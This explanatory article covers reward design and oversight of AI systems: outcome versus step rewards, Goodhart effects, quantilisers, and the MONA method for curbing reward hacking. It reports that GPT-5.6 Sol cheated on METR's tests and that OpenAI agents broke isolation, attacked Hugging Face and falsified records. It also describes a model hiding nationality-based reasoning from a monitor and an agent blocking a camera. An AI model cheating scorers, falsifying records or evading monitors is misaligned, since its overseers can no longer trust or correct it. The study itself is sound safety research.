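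For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and training compared each solution's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 solutions are correct and the format reward is the same for all, each correct solution gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every step gets its solution's score, so a mistaken step in a correct solution also gets +1.7. If all 16 are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if some came close.

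This signal is crude, but a computer can supply it for millions of solutions. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 labels for individual reasoning steps covered 75,000 solutions. At one minute per solution, a person would need about 44 years of full-time work to judge all of R1-Zero's, and many of those were thousands of words long.

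DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling can't keep up with large-scale training.
- A learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole procedure.

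The last objection also applies to learned models that score final answers, and DeepSeek avoided those for reasoning tasks. It relied on fixed rules instead, such as comparing a number with the known answer or running a program against a set of tests. DeepSeek accepted that step-level reward models are good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs, so the two results are compatible. It also cautioned that its own failure did not prove the method unworkable.

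DeepSeek also left R1-Zero's reasoning alone because it suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because they often leave out the checking and reconsidering that help a model find its own mistakes. R1-Zero learned to check and reconsider its work without being told to, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

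The method worked less well where results were slow or hard to score. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. On a test of fixing real software faults, R1 scored 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without this training. The gap was much wider on AIME, where they scored 79.8% and 39.2%. For general conversation, where no rule can check an answer, DeepSeek did use learned reward models. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

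### Steps and answers in 2026

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), final-answer rewards were still common in 2026 for mathematics, programming and games. It says they require few resources and scale well where a program can check the answer. Step rewards give more detailed feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to hack if developers specify them badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, describes step-level reward models as harder to hack than models that score only final answers. The two books can both be right, because a learned model that predicts whether an answer is correct is much easier to fool than a program that compares it with the known answer.

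The guide also recommends adding a score for each step, equal to the change in an estimate of partial credit. Over a whole solution these scores cancel out, so the strategy that was best for the final score is still best. This speeds up learning, but if a faulty final check made finding the answer key the best strategy, adding step scores doesn't change that.

Other researchers combine the two kinds of label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a reward model that tracks whether the reasoning so far is sound, which can change as each new step introduces or repairs an error. The model learns what sound reasoning looks like from a small number of human labels, and how each solution should end from a large number of checked answers. Allowing for repairs is useful because models like R1 often backtrack after a mistake, whereas Lightman and colleagues' labels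 stopped at the first wrong step. The paper reports that its model outperforms other step-level reward models, both for choosing solutions and for training.

These methods make training on checkable problems more efficient. They are less help when the AI can interfere with the check.

### When the AI works on the score

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test had more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

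GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
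| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

An overseer who looked only at which tasks the model passed would have got the last figure. To get the first, METR had to examine how the model achieved its results, and any cheating it missed would make even that figure too high. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

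In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of how well AI agents can exploit faults in software, agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

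Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, which prompted many of the agents to look for ways to cheat. An agent can pass an impossible task only by deceiving or tampering with the scorer, so developers who know that a task is impossible can use it to detect cheating.

The agents also believed that the scorer would read the records of their work to check how they had reached their answers. METR believes OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Some agents looked for ways to falsify their records, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. An overseer who reads an AI's records to judge its results therefore has to keep those records where the AI can't alter them.

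METR inferred the agents' motives from their messages and written reasoning. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The incident also does not establish that training on results caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour.

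### When an overseer can afford to wait for results

Whether an AI's plan can acceptably be judged only after execution depends on how much of the harm can be undone. In an invented example, 2% of an AI's plans are harmful and each harmful plan causes a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss per plan is 20. A check after execution detects 90% of the harm but can reverse only 30% of what it detects. It therefore recovers 27% of the loss, leaving an expected loss of 14.6 per plan.

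The overseer could add two earlier checks. A review of the written plan catches 60% of harmful plans, and a trial run catches 70% of those the review misses. The expected loss is then

L = p × H × (1 − r) × (1 − t) × (1 − d × v)

Here p is the probability that a plan is harmful, and H is the amount of harm a harmful plan would cause. The review catches a share r of harmful plans, and the trial catches a share t of the rest. The later check detects a share d of the remaining harm, and v is the share of detected harm that the overseer can reverse.

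| Checks | Expected loss per plan |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Later check only | 14.6 |
| Plan review only | 8 |
| Plan review and trial run | 2.4 |
| Plan review, trial run and later check | 1.75 |
| All three, but the trial catches only 20% of what the review misses | 4.67 |

A better detector would barely help the overseer who relies only on the later check. Perfect detection would reduce the loss from 14.6 to 14, because 70% of the harm would still be permanent. If the overseer could instead reverse 95% of the detected harm, the loss would fall to 2.9 with the original detector.

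Suppose that a plan review causes a loss of 5, counting staff time and the good plans it wrongly refuses, and that the later check happens either way. If the overseer can reverse only 30% of detected harm, the review prevents a loss of 8.76, so it is worth doing. If the overseer can reverse 95%, the review prevents a loss of only 1.74, and it is better to let plans run and correct the bad ones afterwards. The two options break even when about 65% of detected harm is reversible.

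This makes it worth making plans reversible. A programmer can keep a backup, and a hospital can keep its old timetable ready. Stopping early also helps if the harm builds up gradually. If a bad timetable does 1,000 units of harm evenly over 25 weeks, a hospital that is warned after five weeks and stops using it then limits the harm to 200. But some harms can't be reversed, such as a patient's death or the publication of private medical records.

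An overseer who relies on reversing harm also needs a measurement that the AI can't influence. Suppose 95% of detected harm is reversible, but the AI learns to hide harm and detection falls from 90% to 30%. With no earlier checks, the expected loss rises from 2.9 to 14.3, almost as high as when most of the harm was permanent.

Expected loss can also hide a very rare disaster. A 0.002% chance of losing 1,000,000 has the same expected loss, 20, as a 2% chance of losing 1,000. The record of 10,000 past plans would probably contain no example of such a disaster, so the overseer would have to look for it before the plan ran.

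This calculation assumes that the trial run does no harm. A real trial might use the new timetable in one ward. If harmful plans did a twentieth of their usual damage there before the hospital stopped them, the expected loss would rise by about 0.3. The trial would still be well worth running if it caught the plans that the review missed.

A trial is likely to catch a harmful plan that the reviewer missed when the fault is practical and hard to see on paper, such as two operations that need the same equipment. It is less likely to catch one when the review and the trial tend to miss the same faults. If both rely only on recorded waiting times, plan C will pass both. In the last row of the table, such shared mistakes reduce the trial's catch rate among the remaining harmful plans from 70% to 20%, and the final loss rises from 1.75 to 4.67.

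The hospital could easily overlook this problem if it tested each check separately. The review catches 60 of 100 harmful plans. A trial with the same blind spots might catch those 60 and 8 of the other 40, for a total of 68, while a trial whose mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's would catch 70 of the 100. The two trials look almost equally good when tested without the review. To tell them apart, the hospital has to run the same harmful plans through both the review and the trial, as Anthropic did with its testers and classifier, and count how many of the reviewer's misses the trial catches.

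## What happens when an AI is selected for a good verdict

The hospital's test measured catch rates on 100 harmful plans, and those rates may not hold once the AI writes a thousand plans and submits the one with the highest score. Good plans score high, but so do plans that the overseer overrates, and a wider search finds more of both.

### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

Suppose an overseer gives each plan a score equal to its true value plus an error. The value and the error are both normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are independent of each other. This overseer is a fairly good judge, since the correlation between score and value is 0.71, compared with the 0.17 that Si and colleagues found for AI-written research ideas.

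The best of 10 plans scores 2.18 on average. Because value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the plan is worth 1.09. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58 and is worth 2.29. The larger search more than doubles both the overestimate and the value of the chosen plan. Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimiser's curse. Here the chosen plan tends to be worth less than its score, but the search does no harm, and an overseer who knows about the overestimate can correct for it by halving every score.

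Now suppose that one plan in 1,000 is worth −5 but scores 10, perhaps because it works like plan C. It wins whenever it is among the candidates.

| Plans compared | Chance that the rare plan is among them | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −2.3 |

True value peaks at about 1.3, when the AI compares 40 to 50 plans. Comparing more plans than that raises the score but lowers the true value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as this pattern in a system that picks among finished answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that picking the highest-scoring of N answers from a language model can work very well with the right N, but leads to reward hacking when N is large.

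The hospital probably wouldn't discover the problem by testing its overseer. A random sample of 100 plans has a 90% chance of missing the rare one, and the overseer's verdicts on the rest would look as good as before. Halving the scores wouldn't help, because the rare plan would still have an estimated value of 5 and rank above every other plan.

These are cases of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, describes four forms. In the regressional form, selecting for high scores also selects for ordinary errors in those scores, as in the example without the rare plan. In the causal form, raising the measure doesn't advance the goal because the two were only correlated. The extremal form arises when plans with extreme scores differ in kind from ordinary ones, and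 the adversarial form when an agent manipulates the measure. The forms tend to appear in that order as optimisation gets stronger, so an overseer who has only seen weak optimisation may have seen only the mildest form.

### How large the errors can get

The rare plan's score is wrong by 15, while most errors in the example are smaller than 1. Much of the theory concerns how often such extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

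Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens as an AI accepts only plans with higher and higher scores, assuming that the error in a plan's score is unrelated to the plan's value. If extreme errors are rare enough, the value of the accepted plans keeps rising, provided value has no upper limit. If errors are heavy-tailed and values are much less so, the value eventually falls back to that of an unselected plan, because a huge score is then far more likely to come from one enormous error than from a high value combined with a fairly large error.

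*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective an overseer can safely be when the score's errors are heavy-tailed and the plans' values lie between fixed limits. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from less than about the top half of plans can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in an example where values were heavy-tailed too, the harm began only when selection reached about one plan in four million.

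When the overseer's errors are unrelated to a plan's value, too much selection at worst makes the search useless. The rare plan does more damage because its high score comes with harm, as in plan C. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when scores and harm are linked this way, selection can make the true value fall without limit, even if the overseer's errors average zero at every level of true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also allow errors to depend on value. If both are normal, plans that score above a high threshold m have an average value of about

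(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of the value (the square of its standard deviation), b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if worse plans tend to have larger errors in their favour. With a and b at 1 and c at 0, the value is half the threshold, in line with the best-of-1,000 example. With a at 1, b at 4 and c at −1.5, the value is minus a quarter of the threshold, so higher scores mean worse plans. But that overseer would also misjudge ordinary plans, and a simple test would reveal the problem. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's more troubling heavy-tailed example, the worst plans are the most likely to have enormous errors, and strong selection drives value to its minimum.

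A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how an innocent mistake in a measure can lead to the selection of a bad program. Each program recommends content for 100 rounds to a user who gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure of user satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8. The best version had a true satisfaction score of 56,539, but the version that the measure ranked highest scored 986.

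Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier experiments had shown that optimising hard against a reward model can reduce the quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the errors depend on quality. For example, an overseer's errors might average zero at every level of quality but vary much more for middling plans than for excellent ones. The highest scores would then go to middling plans.

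### An AI that wants high evaluations

In these examples nobody has tried to fool the overseer. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that any AI whose aim is to find the plan an evaluator would rate highest would look for the overseer's errors on purpose.

He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or make him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. At first the son behaves the same in either case. But a son who cares about her evaluations may notice that she has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve the teacher. He then works a little less and spends more time near the gym. If he becomes clever enough, he may find a meaningless gesture that she would rate at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

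A son who cares about hard work has no reason to make that gesture, because it involves no work. He can still misjudge a plan, but he has a reason to avoid such mistakes because they get in the way of what he wants. A son who wants high evaluations has a reason to exploit his mother's mistakes, because they can get him a higher evaluation.

This can happen without him interfering with his mother, and even if she doesn't exist. An AI that aimed for the plan Einstein would have rated highest after long thought would still look for plans that Einstein would overrate. The problem doesn't come from the complexity of human values either. Turner expects it to arise just as much for an AI that maximises an evaluation of how many flowers it has planted.

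Turner counts approval-directed agents among these designs. Christiano expected them to fail mildly, but Turner expects a capable agent to find actions that the overseer would rate far too highly. Giving the overseer more time or help might not prevent this, since some long sequence of actions could impair the judgement of everyone involved. He accepts that the problem is manageable if the agent has only a few possible actions. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, the agent has an enormous number of options, and the overseer must avoid badly overrating any of them.

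### Can values go wrong in the same way?

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the blog post explaining *MONA*, agreed that an AI searching for high evaluations would exploit the evaluator's errors. But he objected that the alternative has a similar problem. The mother has to teach her son to value hard work, and she could get it slightly wrong. The son might come to value challenging work instead, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, people training an AI to make diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the AI for them, and end up with an AI that values the pictures.

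A capable AI would pursue a wrong value as effectively as it would exploit a flawed evaluator. Shah therefore wanted to compare the argument that an AI might fool its evaluator with the argument that it might have learned the wrong values. He thought Turner had argued against evaluators without making this comparison.

Turner answered that values can tolerate more error than an evaluator can. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, yet both can do well at school. But an AI that searches every possible plan will choose the one plan that the evaluator greatly overrates. Shah replied that he was worried about values directed at the wrong thing, not values with small imperfections. He added that an evaluator can also be imperfect, as long as the AI can't find errors to exploit.

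Another participant supported Turner, arguing that an AI that values diamonds only needs to have the intended aim, while an AI that seeks good evaluations also needs an evaluator that can withstand its search for errors. Shah thinks both requirements depend on people being able to evaluate the AI's plans accurately. Accurate evaluation would let them instil the right values by rewarding the right plans in training, and would also give them an evaluator that is hard to fool.

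Shah conceded that instilling a value might require less accuracy than building an evaluator. An 80% solution might be good enough for the value, while an evaluator might need a 99% solution to withstand an intensive search for plans it rates highly. If so, Turner is right to prefer AIs that directly value what people want them to value. But those percentages were only illustrations, and a wrong value can stay hidden until the AI meets a situation where it matters. Shah also sees an advantage in using evaluations when people don't yet know what they want, because they can later change how they evaluate plans.

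### Trained by verdicts or seeking them

Turner's argument doesn't rule out training an AI with verdicts. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action. If people reward a robot for touching diamonds, it might learn to seek diamonds, shiny objects or the reward itself. Only a robot that learned to seek rewards would have a motive to fool the people who give them.

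But training can favour plans that fool the overseer even if the AI has no such motive. The hospital's AI might learn to reclassify patients because plans that did so earned high scores, without considering how the hospital calculates the score. To test whether the AI is seeking a high score, the hospital could tell it that reclassified patients now count as waiting. If the AI had only learned a habit, it might keep proposing plan C, but if it wanted a high score, it would drop plan C and might look for another gap in the record. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked seem to have been seeking a high score, at least during that test.

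When a judge picks the best of 1,000 plans, a rare plan that it greatly overrates will be picked if it is among them. This can happen without any training, even if the AI has no motive to mislead the judge and writes each plan honestly.

### What selection finds at each point of judgement

Selecting on written plans favours persuasive plans whose harm the reader won't recognise. Selecting on predicted effects favours plans that the predictor overrates or whose harm the prediction leaves out. Selecting on realised effects favours lucky plans and plans that change the measurement.

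The number of plans an overseer can compare also depends on what it judges. A computer can score a million predictions without anyone running a plan, and it can do the same with written plans if a learned model replaces the human reader. A hospital that waits months for each result can compare only a few timetables.

Selecting plans by their realised effects also does harm during the search, because the overseer has to run all 1,000 plans to compare them, rather than judging them before execution and running only the winner. In the invented example, those 1,000 plans include, on average, one worth −5.

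### Searching less hard

The simplest protection is to compare fewer plans. In the table, cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10 raises the average true value from −2.3 to 1.0. If the rare plan didn't exist, the same cut would lower the average from 2.29 to 1.09. The overseer usually won't know whether such a plan exists.

An AI can also compare many plans without always choosing the highest-scoring one. A quantiliser picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of them. With 1,000 candidate plans, the results would be roughly as follows.

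| How the AI chooses | Chance of choosing the rare plan | True value if the rare plan exists | True value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the top plan | 63% | −2.3 | 2.3 |
| Picks at random from the top 10 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Picks at random from the top 100 | 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Picking at random from the top tenth makes any plan at most ten times as likely as picking at random from all the candidates. The rare plan's chance rises from 0.1% to at most 1%, however well it scores. *Embedded Agency* points out that this is attractive because an overseer can trust a class of actions without having to trust any particular one.

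A 1% chance of picking a harmful plan is still too high if the harm is great enough. If the rare plan were worth −5,000, it would lower the average result by 50, far more than the search gains. Over 100 separate choices, the AI would have a 63% chance of picking such a plan at least once. The chance per choice also stays low only if harmful plans are rare among the candidates. If one candidate in ten were harmful and scored 10, the top tenth would consist almost entirely of harmful plans. An AI that training has already pushed towards high scores might produce such candidates, so developers need a safer source of plans. Turner doubts that they would know which source or cut-off to use.

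A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a threshold. In the invented example, the rare plan makes up about 1% of acceptable plans when the threshold is 2 and about 99% when it is 6. A satisficer with a high threshold is therefore no safer than an AI that takes the top plan.

Developers of language models often use a different limit, a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a model could behave normally 99.9% of the time and give answers that wrongly score a million the other 0.1%. Its average score would rise by about 1,000, and the penalty could be small if the original model sometimes gave such answers too.

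Newer methods try to keep the benefits of a wide search. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes one that treats uncertain scores pessimistically, and proves that its performance does not get worse as the number of candidates grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often a chosen answer beats another in a direct comparison, and offer a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking by that measure. Such proofs rely on mathematical assumptions about the scores and the candidates, and developers would have to check those assumptions before applying the proofs to an AI's plans.

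*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that satisficers and quantilisers are unlikely to be worth using, because they restrict all of an AI's planning, including the harmless part. It is more favourable to shortening the optimisation horizon, which removes the reward for elaborate long-term schemes but lets the AI do as well as it can over shorter periods.

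## Training on approval of each step instead of on results

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) shortens the optimisation horizon to a single step, so nothing that happens later in a task can make an earlier action more likely during training. To make up for the lost foresight, Farquhar and colleagues have an overseer reward each action for how useful it seems for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn long plans, provided that each step looks worthwhile to the overseer before anyone knows how it turns out.

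The researchers compare the strategies that experts can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Assistants, critics and debates are meant to widen that area. MONA instead removes the training pressure that pushes an AI towards strategies experts can't evaluate, which can work even if the overseer wouldn't recognise a bad one.

### How the method works

Instead of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the discounted total that ordinary reinforcement learning uses, MONA credits an action with

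r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the action's own reward, which is often zero for a step that only prepares for later ones. A₁ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Training goes as follows:

1. The AI works through a whole task, one step after another, as it would in ordinary training.
2. An overseer, or a model that stands in for one, scores each action for its usefulness without seeing where it led.
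3. The training program cuts the run into separate one-step episodes, each with its own reward and approval.
4. A standard learning algorithm makes the actions with high one-step totals more likely.

In ordinary training, the AI's foresight comes mostly from trial and error, which can find plans that nobody understands. In MONA it comes from the overseer, who has to see some reason to value a step before rewarding it. Farquhar and colleagues explain in their blog post that the AI could still go beyond what a person would do, by working at a speed or scale that people can't match, or by coming up with a new strategy and explaining why it would work.

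The overseer can spend far longer judging a step than the AI spent on it, and can ask the AI for its reasons, though this gives the AI another opportunity to mislead. But in one experiment, reward hacking returned when the researchers based approval on simulated results.

### An invented example with two steps

Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns a small reward for the quality of its tests and a larger one for the share that its program passes. If it writes tests that check the program rigorously, the program fails some of them. It could instead write tests that are correct but so easy that even a useless program would pass.

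| Tests | Reward now | Reward later | Credit in ordinary training (γ = 1) | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Trivial | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

Ordinary training teaches the AI to write trivial tests, and would do so for any γ above 0.025, whereas MONA teaches it to write genuine ones. With MONA, the AI still learns to write programs that pass its tests in the second step, but it is no longer rewarded in the first step for making the second one easy.

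MONA requires much less of the overseer here. To deter trivial tests in ordinary training, the overseer would have to score them more than 0.40 below honest ones, which requires recognising that they are bad and knowing how much extra reward they will bring later. In MONA, a difference of 0.01 is enough, and the overseer doesn't need to know that trivial tests have any later advantage. But if the overseer scored trivial tests higher than honest ones, MONA would train the AI to write trivial tests.

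### What the theorems establish

Farquhar and colleagues use the concept of a control incentive, which comes from the study of causal diagrams. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the quantity that training maximises. They prove that an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every later state of its environment and every later reward. In MONA, an agent has a control incentive over only the immediate state, reward and approval. The AI in the example therefore has no incentive to make its later program easier to reward.

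The AI does have an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. The theorem also assumes that later results don't affect approval. If they did, the AI would again have an incentive to control those results.

Two more theorems concern performance. The first shows that if approval equals the reward that the best possible policy could expect to collect from then on, MONA produces a best possible policy. The second shows that if approval equals the reward that an expert could expect to collect from then on, MONA does at least as well as the expert from any starting point. The AI can match the expert by taking the same actions, and can do better wherever a different action would leave the expert in a better position. For example, a chess player may fail to find a move but recognise, once someone else has played it, that they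 would win from the new position.

These two theorems assume perfect training and measure performance by the reward, including any flaws in it. In the two-step example, perfect approval would add the later 0.60 and 1.00 to the first step, and an agent trained with MONA would choose trivial tests, just as an ordinarily trained agent does. The method's safety therefore depends on an overseer who either doesn't foresee the gains from a reward hack or foresees them and disapproves.

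### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment is a real version of the invented example. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google language model, on 649 programming problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests. An untrained copy of the model gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The researchers didn't instruct it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for long code. The reward for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

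The model was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. The researchers ran each method ten times with the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether training credited the first step with the reward from the second.

Models given ordinary training wrote correct but trivial tests. A typical test checked that an empty list gave zero, and the program then returned zero for every input. These models earned more of the measured reward than the MONA models, but their programs did worse on high-quality tests not used in training. A developer who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the wrong method. Models in both groups tried trivial tests during training, so MONA didn't succeed just because its models never found the trick.

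Daniel Filan, who interviewed the paper's co-author David Lindner for a podcast, questions how much of this success MONA can explain. If the rater scored only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as demanding ones, and MONA would give the model no reason to prefer either. Lindner replies that the rater probably also favours more comprehensive tests a little, despite its instructions, and that this is probably the main reason the MONA models didn't write trivial ones. The team didn't try a rater that scored only correctness, but Lindner expects the models would still have written reasonable tests, because they did so before this training and it would not have pushed them to stop.

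Lindner also considers the rater realistic, because a person who couldn't say exactly what was wrong with ten near-identical tests would still find them odd and might score them slightly lower. He adds that ordinary training with the same rater still produced reward hacking.

That comparison is good evidence that crediting early steps with later rewards caused the hacking, since nothing else differed between the two methods. It is weaker evidence that MONA leads to good tests, because that result seems to depend on a small preference the rater happened to have. In the invented example, this preference is the 0.01 difference between honest and trivial tests. An experiment with a rater that lacked the preference would show how much MONA depends on it.

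### Deciding on loans

In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. In the data, the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of their cash flow (whether they earned more than they spent) matched it in only 70% of cases. The researchers wanted the model to ignore nationality. The model first summarised each application, and a second model, the monitor, penalised any reference to nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the application using only its own summary. It gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

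With ordinary training, the model got close to a perfect score, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's score dropped sharply, so it had learned to use nationality even though its summaries didn't mention it. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The researchers ran each method five times, again with identical rewards.

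Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers who use a monitor as a training signal should avoid full-horizon reinforcement learning unless they can tolerate the AI hiding reasoning from the monitor. However, the monitor's penalties don't seem to have caused the concealment. When the team accidentally reversed the penalties in one experiment, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, the model still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a monitor can miss hidden reasoning than that penalties cause an AI to hide it.

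MONA still rewarded the model for correct decisions in the second step, so the model could have gained from any accidental trace of nationality in a summary. When Filan asks why this didn't happen, Lindner guesses that training was too weak, or the model not good enough, to pick up such traces, and he accepts that stronger training might change the result. The task also made good summaries easy to write. The applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat most of the facts. Lindner expects MONA to do worse with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also rewards the model for including relevant information.

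A commenter on the blog post asks whether an AI overseer could do just as well by choosing the actions itself. One of the authors replies that the models' true performance rose during MONA training in both experiments. In the loan task, the overseer and the model began as the same AI, so the trained model became better than the overseer would have been on its own. The test-writing result is less convincing, because only the model in training was prompted to perform badly. Some of the improvement may also have come from rewards for passing tests or making correct loan decisions, which didn't depend on an AI's opinion.

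### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a much simpler agent, which moved around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole. The researchers wanted it to push one box into the hole. It received a reward of 1 for each box that went in and lost 0.01 for every move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole for almost twice the reward.

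The researchers computed a policy that pushes in exactly one box and used it to supply the approval. An action's approval was the reward this policy would then collect from the position the action led to. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval because the policy never takes advantage of a blocked camera.

The original researchers released data from a version of the experiment with a neural network. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates in that data:

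| Behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushing in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

In one of the original study's three ordinary training runs, the agent never learned to block the camera, so the 91.5% is not the chance that ordinary training goes wrong. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to push in one box. This took about as many steps as training a new agent, which suggests that MONA removes the incentive to hack and doesn't just prevent the agent from discovering how.

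### Longer horizons and less reliable approval

The grid is small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy for any optimisation horizon from 1 to 50 moves. With accurate approval, the best policy for a horizon of one move behaved as intended. With long horizons, the best policy blocked the camera, because the credit for blocking then included the reward for the second box.

When the researchers also added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task. A longer horizon could make up for this by giving more weight to the rewards themselves. Lindner says horizons of about 5 to 15 moves might work. Larger errors raised the minimum horizon needed for the task but barely changed the horizon at which the agent started to hack, so the workable range shrank.

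With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very unreliable approval. The range of safe horizons also depended on how hard the hack was. When the researchers made the boxes translucent, so that the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. A developer of a real AI system wouldn't know how many steps its easiest reward hack takes and would have to choose a horizon cautiously.

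Lindner was surprised by how little the random errors mattered, but he regards them as fairly harmless because they seldom favour the particular moves that lead to a hack. Filan points out that human errors often follow a pattern. An overseer who consistently liked the first move towards blocking the camera could do more damage than one who made larger mistakes at random.

Overseers will rarely have a perfect policy to base their approval on, so Heath, an independent researcher, tried approval learned from examples. One small model predicted the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

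The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety when an agent gets so little done, and learned approval may not have caused the low success rate. Heath's agents trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, while those in the original experiments, including the MONA agent that reached 99.9%, trained for about a million. Heath presents these as pilot results, mostly from a single run of each configuration. A fair test would train agents on perfect and learned approval for the same number of steps.

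### Reward hacks that need only one step

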